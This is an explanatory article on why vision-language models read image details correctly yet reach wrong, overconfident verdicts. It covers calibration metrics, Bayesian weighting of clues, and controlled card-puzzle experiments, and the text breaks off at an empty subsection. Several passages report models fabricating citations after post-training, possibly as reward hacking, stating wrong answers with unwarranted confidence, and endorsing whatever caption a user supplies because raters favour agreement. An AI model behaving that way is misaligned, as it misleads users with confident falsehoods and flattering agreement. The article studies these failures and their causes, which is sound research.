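# Overconfidence and poor synthesis in vision-language models: correct details, unreliable conclusions

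## How a vision-language model turns an image into a verdict

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use such models, and people give them photographs, receipts, medical scans and screenshots to read and judge. The models often read details very well. A model may make out a blurred shop sign that a hurried person would miss, then name the wrong city without expressing any doubt. Models can read details correctly and still reach bad conclusions partly because of how they produce those conclusions, and partly because of what their confidence does and does not measure.

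### From pixels to text

A user might upload a photograph of a bakery, a parked car and a bus on a flooded street, with the caption "Lisbon, this morning", and ask whether the caption is true.

The system first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. OpenAI's developer guide gives a patch size of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels makes 1,024 patches. Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Vision*, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Large pictures may lose detail before this step. Anthropic's system scales a photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels down to 2,576 by 1,449 for its newer models and to 1,456 by 819 for older ones, so lettering 40 pixels high shrinks to about 27 pixels or 15. Neither company's models receive the file's metadata, the date, camera and sometimes location that a phone stores with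 a picture, so they have to work out the place and time from what the picture shows.

A vision encoder then turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In the usual design, described in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), the encoder flattens each patch into a row of numbers, maps that row to a vector, and passes all the vectors through layers of self-attention, an operation that updates each vector using the others. By the end, the vector for one patch of the bakery sign carries information about the letters in that patch and the street around it.

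A projection layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the user's question as one long sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. In the notation of *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, the probability of a whole answer is a product, which in simplified form reads:

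p(answer) = p(y₁ | image, question) × p(y₂ | image, question, y₁) × p(y₃ | image, question, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the first tokens of the answer, and the upright bar means "given". The product has no separate term for the verdict, so the model generates "the caption is true" by the same procedure as "the sign is in Portuguese", and nothing in that procedure forces the two statements to agree.

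Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for where information is lost along this route. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal states, on the output of each part. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, a probe on the vision encoder named a dog's breed correctly in 91.9% of pictures, and a probe after the projection layer did so in 88.7%. The model's written answers were correct in only 19.9%, so information about the breed usually reached the language model but not the answer. The researchers suspect the cause is the training data, only 0.17% of which concerned dog breeds. Information can also be weak earlier in the route. When the question was whether one object was above or beside another, the probe on the vision encoder already performed poorly.

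Most current models have these three parts, but a few recent ones drop the vision encoder and feed the patches almost directly into the language model. Kimi K3 has an encoder, but it is trained from scratch together with the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, compared these designs using the same data and total computing budget. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as one trained beforehand. Models with no parameters set aside for vision did worse on questions about images, especially those that required reading text and charts. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, found that the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work when it is absent. They predicted that such models would catch up with those that have encoders at around 10²² computing operations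 of training. Brown and colleagues trained up to 2.9 × 10²² operations and still saw a gap. The two studies used different architectures, and Brown and colleagues scored answers while Chen and colleagues scored prediction error, so the results do not flatly contradict each other, but the forecast looks optimistic. Models with and without an encoder both produce the verdict as generated text.

### Reasoning and searching before the answer

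Models like Gemini typically process an image in "a single, static glance" and have to guess at any detail they miss, according to *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026). Newer systems can do more with the image before answering.

A reasoning model writes a long working text, its chain of thought, before it answers. Because each token depends on the tokens before it, any fact the model writes there ("the number plate is Brazilian") becomes part of the input to the verdict. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which could also crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning. With these steps, OpenAI reached 95.7% on V*, a test of visual search. In Google's version for Gemini 3 Flash, from January 2026, the model writes a short program to crop the picture, and the crop becomes part of its input. Google measured a gain of 5 to 10% on most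 vision benchmarks.

Web search adds evidence that the picture does not contain. Reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, could settle the flooded street example in one step, because a copy from last year would refute the caption regardless of the signs in it. As of January 2026, Google was only exploring that tool for Gemini.

The model still has to draw a conclusion from what it has gathered. OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini could misread an image and give a wrong final answer even after cropping and enlarging it correctly, and that repeated attempts at the same problem could follow different lines of reasoning, some of them wrong.

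### Details and verdicts

Suppose a model correctly reports that a bakery sign in a photo is in Portuguese, that a car has a Brazilian number plate, and that a bus belongs to a company in Recife. It then concludes that the photo shows Lisbon. Reading each feature separately is local recognition. "Lisbon" is the overall judgement, which should follow from all the features together.

The integration gap is the difference between how often a model gets the individual facts right and how often its overall judgement is right. If a model got 95% of the facts right across a hundred photographs but named the right place for only 60% of them, the gap would be 35 percentage points. Measuring the gap requires scoring the facts and the conclusion separately, but many tests score only the final answer, which leaves the cause of an error unclear. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) point out in *VL-Calibration* that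 a wrong answer may come from misreading the image or from reasoning badly about an image read correctly, and that a single confidence score for the whole answer mixes the two.

Checking the caption is a verification task, in which the model must determine whether something is what it is claimed to be. Other examples are checking a scan against a suspected diagnosis, or checking a screenshot that a software agent offers as proof that it has finished a job. Unlike plain description, verification starts with a claim, and the model has to look for evidence that would contradict it. One Brazilian number plate is strong evidence against Lisbon. A sign in Portuguese fits Lisbon, but it also fits Recife and Maputo, so the model must estimate how much the sign raises the probability that the caption is correct, as well as read it accurately.

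Many photo verification tasks concern provenance, meaning who took a picture, where and when. Much of this may not be visible in the image. Anthropic warns that Claude cannot tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and that its reply may be wrong if asked, so the model may well answer a question it has no means of settling. In such cases it is better to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. To abstain at the right moments, a system needs some signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

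### Stated and internal confidence

One of two common ways to get such a signal is stated confidence, a level of certainty that the model writes in words ("almost certainly Lisbon") or as a number ("90%"). It is generated text, like the rest of the answer. In the set-up used in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its reasoning first, then its answer, then its confidence figure, so the figure depends on the reasoning already written.

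Internal confidence is the confidence implied by the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) computes it as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the internal confidence is 0.90. For a yes-or-no verdict, researchers can use the first token alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20 has an internal confidence of 0.75 in "Yes".

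This shortcut fails for a model that reasons in text first, because its first token begins the reasoning, not the verdict. The chest X-ray researchers had to leave DeepSeek-R1-7B out of their confidence analysis for that reason. Companies also often do not release the token probabilities of their closed models. A person using a chatbot normally sees only the model's stated confidence.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

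A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Confidence higher than accuracy is overconfidence. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups, and take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the distances, counting each group by its size:

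ECE = (n₁/N) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + (n₂/N) × |acc₂ − conf₂| + …

N is the number of answers, n₁ is the number in the first group, acc₁ is the share of that group that is right, and conf₁ is its average confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. If it gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 58 are right, the gap for that group is 0.02, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.16. Because the formula uses absolute values, ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

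Xiao and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.421 for the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, over thirteen sets of questions about images. Internal confidence, measured from token probabilities, is not always better calibrated than stated confidence. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had an ECE below 0.20, while the ECE of its token probabilities reached 0.44 and 0.49 on two benchmarks. On a third benchmark, MiniCPM-V-2.6's token probabilities were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.26 compared with 0.37 for its stated confidence.

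Calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy, so a model can be well calibrated even when its individual confidence figures are useless. A model that answers 100 questions with 90% confidence each and gets 90 right has an expected calibration error of zero. But the ten wrong answers have the same confidence figure as the ninety right ones, so nobody can use it to pick out which answers to check.

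AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that 0.5 corresponds to random ranking. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that always writes "90%" scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

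A model can also be badly calibrated but very useful. In an example adapted from *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), a model that put 51% confidence on each of its right answers and 49% on each of its wrong ones would have an ECE of 0.49 but a perfect AUROC, so a cut-off at 50% would catch every mistake.

One real model's stated confidence comes close to the constant "90%". *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 photographs of food, each in a clean version and 18 degraded ones. The model chose the name of the dish from four options and was right about 90% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Its internal confidence for the same answers had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a much better AUROC, 0.95. Choosing between the two signals by ECE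 would therefore favor stated confidence, even though it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

Near-constant stated confidence also stays calibrated only while accuracy stays close to it. In the other study of the same model, Ferdous found average stated confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. Under severe low light, accuracy fell to 22% while stated confidence stayed at 0.87, and the ECE rose to 0.65. The size of that fall is uncertain, because Ferdous measured 60% accuracy for the same model at the same darkness in *Bigger or Cheaper?*. The scoring there also credited replies that gave only the name of the dish.

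## Theory: why correct details need not add up to a correct conclusion

The arithmetic below would apply equally to a person working through the same clues, so the integration gap is not unique to AI models. The arithmetic alone does not explain why a model states its wrong verdict so firmly. The best-known explanation for that concerns how developers grade their models.

### Errors accumulate

Suppose a model reads each of n facts correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all of them correctly is pⁿ. For eight facts at 95% each, this is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To get all eight right in 90% of images, the model would need about 98.7% accuracy on each fact.

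This alone can produce an integration gap. Suppose a model compares eight lines of a receipt with an expense claim, and misreading any line makes its verdict wrong. If it scored 95% on the individual lines, it would score 66% on the verdict, a gap of 29 percentage points, even if it reasoned perfectly from what it had read. A gap in test results therefore does not prove faulty reasoning unless the researchers also check whether the model had the facts right when its verdict was wrong.

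The 66% figure assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. Glare or blur tends to cause several misreadings in the same image, so errors concentrate in a few images and more of the others have none. Without the assumption, the share of images with all eight facts right could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors ever occur in the same image, to 95%, if all eight readings always fail together.

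Many verdicts also stay correct despite a misreading. If five clues all point to the same city and the verdict follows the majority, a model that reads each clue correctly 95% of the time will reach the right verdict in 99.9% of images, again assuming independence. Accumulated error is mostly a problem for audits and pass/fail inspections, where one mistake is enough to make the result wrong.

### Clues need the right weights

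A verdict can also fail when the model has read everything correctly, because some clues prove much more than others. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine them. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the clues = odds before × likelihood ratio of clue 1 × likelihood ratio of clue 2 × …

The likelihood ratio of a clue is the probability of seeing it if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true.

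In an invented example, a photograph comes from either city A or city B, with even odds initially. The kerbs have painted markings that appear in 40% of street photographs from A and 2% of those from B, so they favor A by 20 to 1. A tourist in the foreground carries a bag printed with B's name. Such bags appear in 0.6% of photographs from B and 0.5% of those from A, because tourists take their souvenirs to the next city, so the bag favors B by only 1.2 to 1. The combined odds are 20 / 1.2, or about 17 to 1 for A, a probability of 94%.

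Now suppose the model treats the bag like a road sign, favoring B by 50 to 1. The odds become 50 / 20, or 2.5 to 1 for B, which gives B a 71% chance. Any ratio above 20 to 1 for the bag would have made B the more likely answer. The model has read both the kerb and the bag correctly, so checking the details in its description would not reveal the mistake. The model gave the bag too much weight, and that weight never appears in the answer. Models may be especially likely to overweight printed names because they name a place outright, but the strength of that evidence depends on how easily the object can be moved.

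The starting odds matter too. If ten times as many photographs in circulation come from B as from A, the same two clues, correctly weighted, give odds of only 1.7 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of about 63%.

#### Double counting

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent once the city is known. If the tourist's bag were replaced by a restaurant with B's name on its awning, menu and aprons, each of the three alone would favor B by 4 to 1. Multiplied together, they would favor B by 64 to 1, which would outweigh the kerb markings and give B a 76% chance. But a restaurant that serves B's cooking will print the name on all three wherever it is, so the menu and aprons add almost nothing to the awning. Counted as one clue, the restaurant favors B by 4 to 1, and A is still ahead by 5 to 1, an 83% chance.

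A model can make the same error with web search results. Five websites that copied their caption from one news agency provide only one independent piece of evidence. If that evidence favors a conclusion by 3 to 1, a model that counts each website separately gets 243 to 1 (3⁵).

#### Early commitment

Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever the order of the clues. A model that writes its answer token by token may not, because everything it has written becomes input to what follows. If it begins with "This appears to be B", it may then treat neutral features as evidence for B. Five such features, each counted as 2 to 1 for B, come to 32 to 1. Even if the model correctly weighs the bag at 1.2 to 1 for B and the kerb markings at 20 to 1 against, B comes out ahead by 1.9 to 1, or 66%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related effect called snowballing,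 in which one early error leads to more. The paper lists it among the causes that earlier researchers had proposed for false statements by language models.

### Some conclusions depend on relations between facts

So far we have treated each clue as having its own weight. But sometimes the conclusion depends on how the facts fit together, and then we can't determine whether it is correct by checking facts separately, however many we check.

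Each photograph in a hypothetical set shows a clock tower and clear shadows. Half the clocks show nine in the morning and half show three in the afternoon. The shadows are also split evenly between those two times, independently of the clocks. Photographs in which the clock and the shadows agree are genuine, and the rest are composites. The clock shows morning in half of the genuine photographs and half of the composites, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true of the shadows. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1, which means no evidence, even though the clock and the shadows together show whether each photograph is genuine.

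The number of relations between facts also grows faster than the number of facts. Eight facts form 28 pairs. If a model had to compare every pair to reach a conclusion, and each comparison independently had a 99% chance of being right, it would get all 28 right only about 75% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove a small result of this kind for the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Their two test sentences are "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The two words before "her" and "his" are the same, so a trigram model must get the ending wrong at least half the time. Vision-language models do not have this limit, since self-attention can relate any patch to any other, but this does not guarantee that they make the comparison a correct conclusion requires.

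### Why a wrong verdict can come with high confidence

Some of the confidence comes from the errors themselves. With no kerb markings in view, a model that counted the restaurant's awning, menu and aprons as separate evidence would give B a probability of 98% instead of 80%, and an answer that probable would not seem to need hedging. Training also affects how much models hedge, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages hedging.

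*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument in their 2025 paper about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Both versions begin with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Even error-free text leaves gaps. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the way developers measure progress discourages this.

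Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When a wrong answer scores 0 whether or not the model hedged, overconfident wording doesn't lower the score.

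Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

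### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. A model that is right with probability p can expect this score from answering:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, as in the 2026 version.) Awarding t points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

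How well the rule works depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. The model that put too much weight on the tourist's bag gave B a 71% chance. With a penalty of 1 it would answer, because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.43 points. But the real chance of B was under 6%, so answers like this would lose 0.89 points on average. With a threshold of 75% the model would abstain, but only because its inflated estimate happened to be below 75%.

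### Objections to the grading account

A benchmark run after training does not change the model, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use the scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that benchmarks also affect models more directly, because developers use some of them for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn a reward. One example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As in evaluation, a response without the matching number earns zero, so the training itself rewards attempting an answer over abstaining.

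Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, says the reward for guessing starts even earlier, in next-word prediction, where a wild guess is sometimes right. That may explain the guessing better than it explains the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, and that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened after reinforcement learning.

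Human raters are another possible source. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that training on their choices passes this preference on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. This could push a model towards endorsing whatever caption a user supplies. Reforming the benchmarks would not remove either pressure. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared training stages of four small open models. After training on preferences, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points wider on average, while accuracy had barely changed. This fits the explanation, but the comparison is observational, so something else in that stage could be responsible.

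It is also hard to tell whether a model guesses because training rewarded guessing or because it lacks the knowledge. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the two with 900 questions, some about obscure but real publications and court cases, others about ones that do not exist. The rate at which open models fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they did not have. Naboulsi concluded "possibly, but not proven", and a proof would require changing the reward during training.

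Others doubt that any grading scheme could eliminate false answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues offer a counterexample, a system that uses a database of known answers and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) helps reconcile these positions by explaining that a system can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, but the set of questions it can answer with guaranteed correctness may then have to be very small. Wei Xing makes a related practical objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, arguing that confidence thresholds would spoil ChatGPT for its users.

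### Tests of the threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by stating the threshold in each SimpleQA question. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough, and at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

The same experiment better supports the claim about developers' incentives. The researchers added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated and a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

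Moon got less encouraging results from twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models abstained slightly less, by 5.5 percentage points, when the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should make a model abstain more. Moon then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". At the 75% threshold, this raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but the rate still hardly changed with the threshold. The models barely took the threshold into account even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

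Wording also mattered for a larger model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an instruction written for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find one that worked.

Kalai and colleagues propose that developers select models under the new rule, not just mention it to models selected under the old one, so these results do not refute their proposal. But training models under the new rule is not straightforward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning with error penalties can collapse, and by Moon's account the model can end up abstaining on everything. Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two thresholds, 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold it was not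 trained on, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking it to reply in a few words made it answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

All these experiments used text questions. The mathematics also applies to images, since tokens can represent both images and words, but a model that follows the rule on trivia may not follow it when judging a photograph.

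### Telling the causes apart

This theory does not identify the cause of a particular mistake. When a model names B for a photograph taken in A, it may have misread the kerb, given the bag too much weight, counted one clue three times, or settled on B in its first sentence. The answer could be the same in each case. The model's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because it may list clues that had little influence on the answer. High stated confidence is just as ambiguous, since it could come from badly weighted evidence or from training that rewarded sounding sure.

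However, changing the input can help distinguish these causes. If a model still gives the wrong verdict when it receives all the correct facts in writing, misreading cannot be the whole explanation. A verdict that changes with the order of the clues suggests early commitment, and one that changes when a redundant clue is removed suggests double counting. If the model switches from B to A after being told that tourists carry such bags everywhere, it had probably given the bag too much weight.

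## Controlled experiments: every fact read correctly, the decision still wrong

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) changed the input in several of these ways, using puzzles small enough for a program to check every possible answer. They generated the puzzles themselves, so they knew every fact a model had to read and could score its reading and its decision separately.

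Earlier researchers had measured a similar gap in text-only models. A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. This is called the compositionality gap, a name that *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) traces to a 2022 study of GPT-3 models by Press and colleagues. The 2025 paper also confirms the effect in newer models. Dai and colleagues looked for a visual counterpart in decisions that each depend on many more facts.

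### The card-selection task

Each puzzle is a picture of two, four, six or eight cards. Each card shows an item's cost, weight, value, color and type, and lists the items it is compatible with. The model must choose three items, or both if there are only two. They must stay within a cost budget and a weight budget, include a required color, not include too many items of one type, and all be compatible with each other. An item's value doesn't affect whether a choice is valid. The researchers made 400 puzzles of each size, 1,600 in all, and kept only puzzles with exactly one valid answer.

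Here is an invented puzzle with four cards, leaving out the values:

| Item | Cost | Weight | Color | Type | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | yellow | alpha | B, C, D |
| B | 8 | 4 | red | beta | A, C, D |
| C | 6 | 3 | blue | beta | A, B |
| D | 4 | 6 | green | gamma | A, B |

The task is to choose three items with a total cost of at most 20 and a total weight of at most 15, including at least one yellow item and no more than one of type alpha, all compatible with each other. There are four possible choices:

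- A, B and C cost 21, which is 1 over the budget.
- A, C and D are the cheapest at 17 and meet every other condition, but C and D are incompatible.
- B, C and D include the same incompatible pair and have no yellow item.
- A, B and D cost 19, weigh 15, include a yellow item and one alpha, and are all compatible, so this is the answer.

A model could read the whole table perfectly and still answer "A, C, D" because it never compared C's list with D.

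The scoring gives no partial credit. A model gets credit for reading a puzzle only if it correctly reports all six attributes of every card when asked about each card separately, and credit for the decision only if it names every valid item and no others. In the main experiment, the decision prompt requires the model to return only a list of items, so it cannot write out any working before it answers.

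### Results for eight models

Dai and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including three sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Google's Gemma 3. Shown one card at a time, seven of the models read all 8,000 cards correctly, and InternVL3-8B misread one. The models' decisions were much worse. The table gives the percentage of valid answers, with the success rate of random choice added for comparison.

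| Model | 2 cards | 4 cards | 6 cards | 8 cards | 8 cards, as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.75 | 53.00 | 18.00 | 5.75 | 15.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 | 76.00 | 29.50 | 12.25 | 19.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 90.50 | 39.25 | 18.50 | 28.25 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 52.50 | 15.75 | 10.25 | 16.50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 71.75 | 23.50 | 12.50 | 9.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 70.50 | 33.75 | 19.75 | 33.50 |
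| InternVL3-8B | 100 | 76.00 | 29.50 | 14.00 | 32.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99.00 | 43.00 | 11.00 | 4.75 | 15.25 |
| Random choice | 100 | 25 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Gemma-3-27B did best on pictures of eight cards, with valid answers in 79 of 400 puzzles. It had read every card correctly, so its integration gap was about 80 percentage points.

The fall in scores from two cards to eight is a poor measure of how the gap grows. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, adding cards makes the search harder as well as giving the model more facts to combine. The model has no choice to make with two cards, since it must pick both, but with eight only one of the 56 possible sets of three is right. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored about twice the chance rate with four cards and about three times with eight, so its ability did not clearly collapse as the puzzles grew. The low scores at eight cards are more informative than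 the decline, because checking 56 combinations is tedious but not difficult.

#### Reading the cards in the full grid

Reading a card on its own is easier than finding and reading it among seven others, so the researchers repeated the reading questions with the full grid in view for four of the models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still read every card correctly in 362 of the 400 eight-card puzzles, but it made a valid choice in 5.80% of those 362, almost the same as its 5.75% overall. InternVL3-8B read every card correctly in 389 puzzles and made a valid choice in 13.37% of them. Misreadings that accumulate over many cards cannot explain these failures if the models read the cards as well when choosing as when answering questions about them.

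Gemma-3-4B read the cards less accurately. It got 87% of individual cards fully right, but read all eight correctly in only 142 of the 400 puzzles. Yet its choices were valid in 10.6% of the puzzles it had read perfectly and 10.1% of the others. If misreading had been its main problem, that gap should have been much larger.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B read all eight cards correctly in only eight puzzles, mostly because it made mistakes in the compatibility lists. It therefore cannot be assumed to read the full grid correctly, and eight puzzles are too few to measure a gap. The researchers did not run this control on Gemma-3-27B, so its perfect reading score comes only from cards shown one at a time.

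The control is also limited for every model, because the reading questions and the decision are separate runs. A model that reports a cost correctly when asked may have represented it incorrectly while choosing.

### Testing other explanations

#### Text instead of pictures

With eight cards, seven of the eight models did better when given the same facts as text, and Gemma-3-12B did slightly worse. No model got more than 33.5% right with text. Vision therefore causes some of the failures, but most remain without images.

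#### Finding cards without choosing a combination

A model might understand the constraints but be unable to locate three cards in a grid and return their names in the required format. To test this, Dai and colleagues asked four of the models to name the three cards in the valid answer, giving them a description of each card, such as "cost=13", that fitted no other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this correctly for 97.5% of eight-card puzzles, compared with 12.25% when it had to choose the combination itself. Gemma-3-12B scored 97.25% and 12.5%. So locating and naming cards was not the main obstacle for these two models, though Gemma-3-4B managed this simpler task only 65.75% of the time.

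#### One type of constraint at a time

The researchers also removed constraints. They kept only the color and type rules, only the budgets, or only compatibility, and accepted any set of three cards that satisfied the remaining rules. Removing rules also makes more answers correct, so the results for eight cards need a comparison with chance:

| Rules kept | Valid sets out of 56, on average | Random choice | Range for four models |
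|---|---|---|---|
| Color and type | 36.3 | 65% | 90.25–95.75% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 37.25–55.75% |
| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 11.75–48.00% |
| All | 1 | 1.8% | 6.00–14.25% |

The models handled color and type well, but budgets alone were hard for them, even though more than a quarter of all sets were within budget. Qwen2.5-VL-7B satisfied the color and type rules 95.25% of the time, the budgets 49.5% and compatibility 29.75%. If it passed each test independently at those rates, it would pass all of them 14.0% of the time, close to its actual score of 13.25% with all the rules. The comparison is rough, because a model looks for a different set when the rules change. Still, it suggests that this model struggled mainly with adding up numbers and comparing pairs across several cards, and that applying all the rules at once added little difficulty.

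#### A different kind of puzzle

Dai and colleagues tested whether the gap was specific to choosing sets by having the same four models find the cheapest route through a network. Each card described one link, giving its start, end and cost. The correct route always had three links, while the number of cards rose from four to sixteen. All four models read every link correctly when they saw it alone. They found the correct route in 94% to 99.75% of puzzles with four cards, but in only 13.25% to 42.5% with sixteen.

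A model could have solved the puzzle simply by picking the three lowest-cost links, because every wrong link cost more than the entire correct route. The correct links were also always numbered 01, 02 and 03. These cues make the models' poor results more striking, but they also make the puzzle a weak test of route planning. The researchers report the same pattern in a stricter version with random link numbers and overlapping costs.

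Text affected the models differently here too. It raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 40.5% to 71.25% with sixteen links, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 39% to 27.75%. No single split between seeing and deciding fits every model and task.

### Looking inside the models

A model that fails to give the right answer may still hold information about it. Dai and colleagues recorded the internal state of four models at the last token of the prompt and trained probes on it. Some probes predicted whether a card belonged to the valid set, and others predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

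With four cards in the picture, the probes for individual cards had an AUROC of at least 0.96, even for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which chose the right set only 53% of the time. With eight cards, the average fell to between 0.69 and 0.73 across models. The probes that predicted whether the answer would be correct did worse, scoring 0.52 to 0.61 with eight cards (0.5 is chance). Probes of the model's state therefore identified the right cards more reliably than they predicted whether the model would choose them.

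This does not mean that the model had found the answer but failed to write it down. Cheap cards with many compatible partners are probably more likely to be in the valid set, so a probe could do fairly well by picking up those features. Dai and colleagues point out that good predictions about separate cards need not combine into a valid set, and that a probe may use information that the model does not.

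#### Replacing internal states

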